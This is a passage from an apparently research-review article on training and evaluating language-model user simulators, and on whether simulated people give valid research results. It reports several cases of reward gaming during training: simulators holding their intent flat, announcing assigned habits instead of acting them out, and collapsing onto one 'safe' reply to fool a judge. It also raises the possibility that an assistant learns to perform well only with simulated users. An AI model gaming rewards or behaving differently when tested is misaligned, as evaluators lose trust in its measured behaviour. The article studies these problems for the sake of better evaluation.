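The reward for the hesitant customer is exp(−1/3), or about 0.72, with a small penalty for the extra turn. A customer whose interest fades from 3 to 2 to 1 has a D of 6 and gets exp(−2), or about 0.14. One who stays at 4 throughout has a D of 2 and would get about 0.51. The researchers found that simulators tended to exploit this by keeping their intent nearly constant, so they multiply the reward for such flat sequences by 0.2.

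### Matching decisions

Real customers converted in 51.24% of the test sessions, which isn't the usual rate because the researchers had balanced the test set. TRACER's simulated customers converted in 50.5%. Those simulated by general-purpose models that hadn't been trained on these conversations converted in 5.8% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) to 79.7% (Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro). TRACER also matched the outcome of individual sessions 79.2% of the time, compared with 51 to 58% for the general-purpose models.

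TRACER's overall conversion rate is more accurate than its rates for smaller groups. In groups of sessions with similar customers and the same merchant, its conversion rate was off by an average of 16.5 percentage points. These groups contained only about five sessions each, so chance explains some of the error.

With fine-tuning alone, the simulator learned to write like a customer, but its conversion rate was far too low, at 12.2%. Reinforcement learning corrected most of this even without the multi-turn part of the training. Adding that part raised accuracy on individual sessions from 74.3% to 79.0%. Replacing the flexible matching of intent levels with strict turn-by-turn matching lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points.

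Trained annotators then compared real and simulated conversations from 500 sessions, with both customers fitting the same profile. They picked out the real customer more than 98% of the time against a general-purpose model, 61.8% against the fine-tuned simulator and 49.5% against the full TRACER. The added rewards didn't score the wording directly, so better decisions and pacing may have made the conversations more convincing.

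The annotators also marked what seemed non-human about the simulated customers:

| Reason | Gemini | Doubao-pro | Fine-tuning only | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human imperfections | 96.6% | 98.8% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 78.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 85.8% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Sentences too neatly structured | 43.4% | 50.6% | 29.6% | 17.0% |
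| Out of character | 38.4% | 46.2% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| Mechanical replies | 8.0% | 82.4% | 13.8% | 4.4% |

Excessive politeness was a less common complaint, at 14% for Doubao-pro and under 1% for Gemini. The percentages partly reflect the annotators' instructions, which listed typos and fillers as signs of a human, with complete, well-structured answers as signs of AI. Training still reduced some faults much more than others. Fine-tuning on real messages nearly eliminated information overload, but annotators still found more than a quarter of TRACER's customers too cooperative.

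### Good style, easy to detect

*MIMESIS* describes a nine-billion-parameter simulator that had longer training and was tested with an automated judge instead of people. It first learned to predict users' messages from 21.2 million examples. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. It learned to write such private thoughts before each public message.

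The researchers then trained the simulator with reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which taught 13 awkward habits that users showed in those conversations. For example, users judged an answer by a standard they hadn't mentioned, added requirements after the assistant had made progress, or didn't answer its questions. A judge rewarded the simulator for showing the assigned habit at a suitable moment while staying natural and on task. At first, the simulator announced the habit in 41% of its attempts ("as a frustrated customer, I will now...") instead of acting it out. After the researchers halved the reward for these attempts, the announcements largely disappeared within 50 training steps.

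The table compares the simulator with general-purpose models and HumanLM, another trained simulator. Style scores run from 1 to 5. The last column shows the gap between 50% and the judge's accuracy at telling human conversations from simulated ones, so lower is better.

| Simulator | Writing style | Interaction style | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.92 | 3.90 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.88 | 3.91 | 46.7 |
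| GPT-5.5 | 3.81 | 3.92 | 48.7 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 3.70 | 3.73 | 38.7 |
| HumanLM-8B | 3.15 | 2.92 | 50.0 |

The style scores and the judge rank the models differently because the judge can use giveaways that the style scores miss. Training the simulator on awkward habits seems to have removed some of these giveaways, since the distance was 38.7 with that training and 41.0 without it. But 38.7 is still far from success, as it corresponds to a judge that is right about 89% of the time, assuming that the judge's errors weren't mostly in the simulator's favour.

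### One safe answer

A simulator can also pass every comparison of single replies and still misrepresent the people it simulates. Kang and colleagues point out that a judge of single replies can't take variety into account. If some human replies look more human than others, a simulator can best fool the judge by always giving the most human-looking reply.

Suppose an assistant asks why a customer wants to change a booking. Sixty per cent of real customers give a short reason, and 40% write something odd, such as "because". A judge compares a real reply with a simulated one, always considers the short reason more human, and guesses when both replies are of the same kind. A simulator that copies the real proportions is picked over the real customer in half of the comparisons. A simulator that always gives a short reason is picked whenever the real reply is odd (40% of comparisons) and in half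 of the rest (30%), for a total of 70%. The judge therefore prefers the simulator that never produces the odd replies that 40% of real customers give.

The cap in Turing-RL doesn't prevent this, because it limits how convincing each reply needs to be, not how often the simulator repeats it. The judge is given each user's earlier messages, so the safest reply should differ between users, but the simulator might still give the same user the same kind of reply too often. Wang and colleagues scored replies for human-likeness, similarity of content, and fit with the context and the user, but not for variety.

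TRACER's flat sequences of intent are a related case, in which a simulator earned a fair reward by taking a safe middle course. Kang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training on a judge's scores made a model assign lower probability to what people had actually said. Wang and colleagues tried a reward based on that probability, and Sonnet rated the resulting simulator less human-like than Turing-RL. Each kind of training may do best on the measure closest to its target.

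Training by imitation is less prone to this problem. A model that learns to predict real messages incurs a large loss whenever it gives one a very low probability, so it has to allow for unusual messages. This fits the result for UserLM, whose first messages were as varied as real users'.

Kang and colleagues propose a discriminator that compares many simulated replies with many real ones and is retrained each time the simulator changes. In the booking example, a set of replies with no odd ones would be easy to recognise as simulated, so the simulator would have to restore the missing 40%. They also recommend a discriminator that uses a language model's internal activations, because embeddings built to capture meaning may lose the emotion and manner of a reply. They expect this approach to need a lot of data and have not tested it.

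Even if no person notices the difference between real and simulated users, an assistant trained on simulated ones might learn to recognise them and improve only when it talks to them. Kang and colleagues think that a discriminator with access to the assistant's own activations would guard against this.

### Starting from a base model

Kang and colleagues also recommend starting from a base model, as does *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley.

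Kang and colleagues tested this with MAUVE, a score that compares a set of simulated replies with a set of human ones. It is close to 1 when the two sets cover the same range in similar proportions, so a simulator can't score well by repeating one good reply. On Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 and instruction-tuned versions scored considerably lower.

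These scores are for single replies, each written to continue a real conversation. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes wander off topic and may lose track of a person's aims in a long conversation. They also compared how people and models order their conversational moves, such as giving information or making a request, in task-oriented dialogues. In one system, a base model wrote replies and an instruction-tuned model chose among them. On a scale where 0 means the same proportions as people, this system scored 0.088 for single moves and 0.280 for sequences of three. It was still closer to people on these sequences than either kind of model alone.

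TRACER started from an instruction-tuned model, and human annotators still couldn't tell its simulated customers from real ones, so a base model isn't essential for fooling people. Naous and colleagues compared the two starting points, but TRACER didn't, so it is unclear whether a base model would have made its customers more varied or less cooperative.

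## Does a more lifelike simulation give more accurate results?

A more lifelike simulation sometimes gives more accurate results. In one detailed experiment on search engines, a more lifelike simulated user gave a much better estimate of how well a search would serve people, but it wasn't needed to find out which search engines were better.

A simulation is realistic if it resembles human behaviour, and valid if the conclusions researchers draw from it also hold for people. It can be valid for one conclusion but not another. For example, simulated customers might correctly show which of two booking assistants is better but give the wrong success rate for both. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) found that making a simulator behave more like real users doesn't necessarily improve its predictions of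 how well a system will help them.

### Easy to detect but useful

Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, tested four programs that simulate clicks on search results. Each program ranked ten artificial search systems, and Zerhoudi compared its ranking with one based on existing judgements of which documents were relevant. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. These are the results for one collection of real search sessions:

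| How the simulator clicks | Discriminator's AUC | τ |
|---|---|---|
| By position and relevance | 0.577 | 0.778 |
| The same, but stops when satisfied | 0.768 | 0.822 |
| By position only | 0.747 | −0.067 |
| In the style of a language model | 0.804 | 0.956 |

The discriminator detected the last simulator most easily, because that simulator examined results too far down the page. Yet the same simulator ordered 44 of the 45 pairs of systems correctly. The position-only simulator was harder to detect but useless for ranking systems, because it did not use the results' content.

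Across two collections, the AUC hardly correlated with τ (0.09). The 48 runs covered only four simulators, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. A narrower measure of realism, how closely the depth of clicks matched people's, predicted good rankings better (absolute correlation 0.43).

### A simulated searcher

*AutoSim* describes a simulated user for conversational search, in which people look for information through a series of messages. One part of the simulator, the judge, reads the passages a search system returns and scores how satisfied the user would be. Another part writes the user's messages.

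The researchers had the judge rank twelve search systems on conversations from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and compared its rankings with official relevance judgements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.66 for 2023 and 0.91 for both later years, so about eleven of the 66 pairs of systems were in the wrong order for 2023 and about three for each later year. Removing the persona did not reduce agreement. When the researchers repeated the scoring for 2023, τ was 0.79 without a persona and 0.72 with one. The judge was less reliable for systems of similar quality. Among the six closest systems in 2023, τ was only 0.33, which could be due to chance.

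The messages were much less realistic. The prompted simulator averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and a discriminator separated the two with an AUC of 0.88. A one-line instruction to be brief, automatic rewriting of the prompt, and examples of real messages lowered the AUC only to about 0.85 at best.

Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on real messages brought the AUC down to 0.45. The model then trained for four more rounds on its own messages that a discriminator rated most human, but the AUC stayed between 0.42 and 0.50. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore already produced all the measurable improvement. The test used only 82 held-out conversation turns, so 0.45 is probably no different from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

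Three people also read full dialogues and tried to pick out the real user. They were right in 28 to 30 of 30 trials against the prompted simulator, but in only 4 to 11 against the fine-tuned one. The researchers conclude that people can't tell the fine-tuned simulator from a real user. But guessing would give about 15 correct answers, and a score of 4 is too low to be chance. At least one reader noticed a difference and mistook the simulator for the human, as happened with GPT-4.5 in the Turing test.

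### Searches that only seem to work

More realistic messages couldn't have changed the ranking of search systems, because that test used only the judge. They did change the estimate of how well a search works. The researchers entered the real and simulated users' messages into a simple keyword search and scored the first five results by nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. If relᵢ is the relevance of the result in position i,

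DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to 5,

and nDCG is the DCG divided by the highest DCG possible. Suppose two passages are relevant, each with a relevance of 1, and the search finds only one of them, in third place. The DCG is 1 / log₂ 4, or 0.5. A perfect search would score 1 + 1 / log₂ 3, or 1.63, so the nDCG is 0.31.

The table shows how far each simulator's average nDCG was above or below that of real users, on 116 turns from 2024 and 41 from 2023.

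| Source of the query | Words | Error, 2024 | Error, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator | 28 | +0.136 | +0.009 |
| Prompted to be brief | 9 | +0.087 | −0.028 |
| Prompted, then cut to human length | 11 | +0.071 | −0.042 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 12 | +0.014 | +0.015 |

The unrealistic messages were misleading mainly where the search was failing. In 2024, real users' searches almost always failed, with an average nDCG of 0.016, while the prompted simulator's searches averaged 0.15. A developer who tested with that simulator and required at least 0.05 before release would have approved a system that was nearly useless to real users. On 86% of the turns, the real user's message retrieved nothing relevant. On those turns, the prompted simulator's message retrieved something relevant 57% of the time and the fine-tuned simulator's 14%. In 2023, when real users' searches worked better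 (average nDCG 0.080), no simulator had a detectable bias.

The cause is unclear. Length explained only 2% of the variation in nDCG, and the brief prompt still gave an overestimate.

The fine-tuned simulator's error of 0.014 was not statistically detectable, but it was nearly as large as the real users' score. The "real users" were also the evaluation's organisers, who wrote the messages themselves. The keyword search seems to have received each message without the preceding conversation, which short human messages often depend on. In the 2023 conversations, filling in that context raised the keyword search's nDCG from 0.088 to 0.225. Real users would do better in a system that uses context, and the prompted simulator's error might shrink.

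### Errors that cancel

A comparison can be right even when the figures behind it are wrong. If a model overstates support for a policy by 15 points in both Kenya and Japan, the difference between them is still correct. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how often this happens in six language models that answered 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries.

All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and about two-thirds of this shared part was the same in every country. Agreement among several simulators is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Comparing countries removed the part of the error that was the same everywhere, but the average error fell only from 19.9 to 16.6 percentage points. Of the differences between countries, 20% were clearly within ten points of the human result, 32% clearly were not, and the rest were too uncertain to classify.

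Human answers from other countries helped more. Zerhoudi measured the average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced the error of those estimates from 19.4 to 12.9 points. This correction works only if the groups have the same error, which was not true of Pew's digital twins.

### Customers from four countries

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, an AI agent succeeded more often with most simulated customers than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

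They first ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They then picked three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from those where the agent had never succeeded to those where it always had, so the success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With American participants it was 45.2%. The two averages are close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The calibration error (ECE), which averages the size of the gap at each level, was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people in 30.8% of the tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, but in only 39.0% of those where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

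Task selection explains some of the first gap. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks at the hardest level were probably easier than they seemed.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
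| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The calibration errors are also uncertain, because most groups had about 40 people who did four tasks each, which gives about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With so few conversations, even a perfect simulator would show an error of around five points by chance.

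The difference between the American groups is better established. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Everyone in the first group was White and everyone in the second was Black, so the study can't separate dialect from race. Among people over 55 the gap was 19 percentage points, but only 22 of them were in the second group. A single simulated customer produces only one success rate, so it can't match the results for both groups.

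The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. People didn't do the full set, so it is unknown which figure is closer to the agent's success rate with human customers.

Simulated customers also gave a misleading picture of why conversations failed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A developer who relied on the simulation would work on the agent's own mistakes and miss its difficulty with confused customers. Prompting the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the calibration error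 for some of the worst-represented groups, so a more realistic manner can improve accuracy here.

### Does the customer get annoyed?

Developers often want to test an assistant that behaves differently from any in the simulator's training data. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) at Google devised a test for this in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes. A good assistant handled about four-fifths of the tasks. The rest went to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched with incomplete product information. Participants then rated their feelings at each turn and reported more frustration with the bad assistant.

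Meshi and Goldman (2026) use the counterfactual test to measure how a simulator trained only on conversations with the good assistant reacts to the bad one. They tested a Gemini model fine-tuned on those conversations and a simulator that received three similar ones as examples at every turn. Both became more frustrated with the bad assistant, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. A third simulator had only written instructions, including one to quit if it felt too annoyed. It largely failed to adapt and stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

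A discriminator's scores did not reveal this difference. They averaged 0.004 for the simulators' conversations, where 1 means certainly human. Even a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. The fine-tuned simulator would fail any such test of realism, but it is much better than the prompted one for finding out whether a new assistant irritates people.

The evidence about frustration is indirect, because an LLM judge inferred how frustrated customers were from the text. On real conversations, the judge's ratings agreed only weakly with what customers reported (τ of about 0.17), and human readers did no better. The simulators sounded frustrated in the right places, but they may not have matched what customers felt. Meshi and colleagues also tested only one kind of bad assistant.

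### Pilot studies and final results

The dispute over replacing human participants is partly about what the simulations would be used for. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. They regard complete studies without human participants as a later goal.

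Some of Anthis and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.91. Ordinary people's predictions reached 0.84, so many of the results must have been easy to guess. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that Hewitt's team didn't report how well GPT-4 did on the experiments that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

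In that study, the prompt told GPT-4 to predict how people would respond, rather than to role-play a person. Anthis and colleagues recommend using such prompts more because an expert's forecast may be less affected than a role-played answer by a model's tendency to give answers that please the user. If they are right, the most accurate method for some studies does not involve simulating a lifelike person.

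They favour testing whether a simulation can predict results that can't be in the model's training data. Ideally, researchers would publish the predictions before collecting human data, alongside forecasts by human experts. Success with one kind of study would then justify more trust in simulations of the same kind.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, accept simulations for exploration. But they argue that neither past success nor experiments in which people fail to tell simulated answers from human ones can justify using simulations alone to confirm a hypothesis. A model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the thing under study. In the invented survey on banning cars, for example, the overall average was right but the gap between young and old was wrong.

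They also see a risk in pilot studies. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also showed effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 10 are correct, and screens them with a model that has both of those rates. About 8 of the correct ideas and 75 of the incorrect ones will pass. Fewer than one in ten of the ideas that pass will be correct, which is no better than picking at random. This is a worst case, since the rates varied between models and some of the human studies may have missed real effects.

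For firm conclusions, Hullman and colleagues want human answers in the same study. One method starts with the human average and adjusts it:

estimate = H − λ(S₁ − S₂).

H is the average of the human answers, S₁ the average of simulated answers for the same people, and S₂ the average for a much larger simulated sample. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If H is 3.2, S₁ is 3.8, S₂ is 3.9 and λ is 1, the estimate is 3.3. The model's answers are 0.6 too high on average, but this doesn't bias the estimate because the formula uses only the difference between S₂ and S₁. The gain in precision has been small so far. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

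Wang, Wu and colleagues are more sceptical and consider current simulations unreliable for social, economic, policy and psychological research. Some of their evidence is about ability more than resemblance to people, such as GPT-4's lower returns than human traders (28% against 39%). A more relevant result is that GPT-4's human-likeness rating fell from 51% after three turns of conversation to 13.3% after twenty. They also warn that a model may recognise an experiment and change its answers, whereas researchers usually keep human participants unaware of a study's exact purpose.

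They call for continuous validation at several levels, and consider policy simulations especially hard to check because a real-world test would be so expensive. Anthis and colleagues hope that simulations will eventually be useful for policies that are expensive to test, and suggest validating parts of a large simulation with smaller human studies. That would help, but it could miss errors that arise only when the parts interact, such as excessive agreement among models that talk to one another.

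### When realism hides the cause

*Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) argues that even flawless simulated people would often be a poor way to explain how a society works, because a model explains by leaving things out.

Their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads. If F(t) is the share of people who have adopted it by year t, the share who adopt it in that year is

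f(t) = [p + qF(t)] × [1 − F(t)],

where p is the influence of advertising and q the influence of other people. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, 1% of people adopt the product at the start and about 4% a year once half the population has it. A researcher who wants to know what word of mouth contributes can change q and run the model again.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 language models, among them Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. One step of the Bass model is a year, but a conversation takes minutes, so a single chat has to represent a year of influence. If Novy and Stony talk naturally, they spend most of the chat on the weather and gossip. If the researcher tells them to discuss only the product, the chat becomes unnatural. A rule such as "adopt it if three friends have it" would make the conversation pointless. Stony also has to be cautious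 enough to stay in character, yet change his mind over the decades as real people do. At the end, the researcher has thousands of pages of dialogue and an adoption curve, but no equivalent of q to adjust.

Comparing the results with human data wouldn't fully answer this objection, since the curve could match real sales for reasons nobody can identify. The argument therefore applies mainly to research that seeks causes. Zeng and colleagues see language models as well suited to training, role play and the study of arguments, where the wording matters and a conversation can take as long as it naturally would. A simulated patient for medical students is one example.

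The argument rests on a thought experiment and somewhat overstates the difficulty. A researcher could stop half the simulated people from talking to their neighbours, repeat the simulation many times and measure how much more slowly the product spreads. This would estimate the effect of conversation in the simulated town, but the researcher would still need human data to find out whether the effect holds in a real one.
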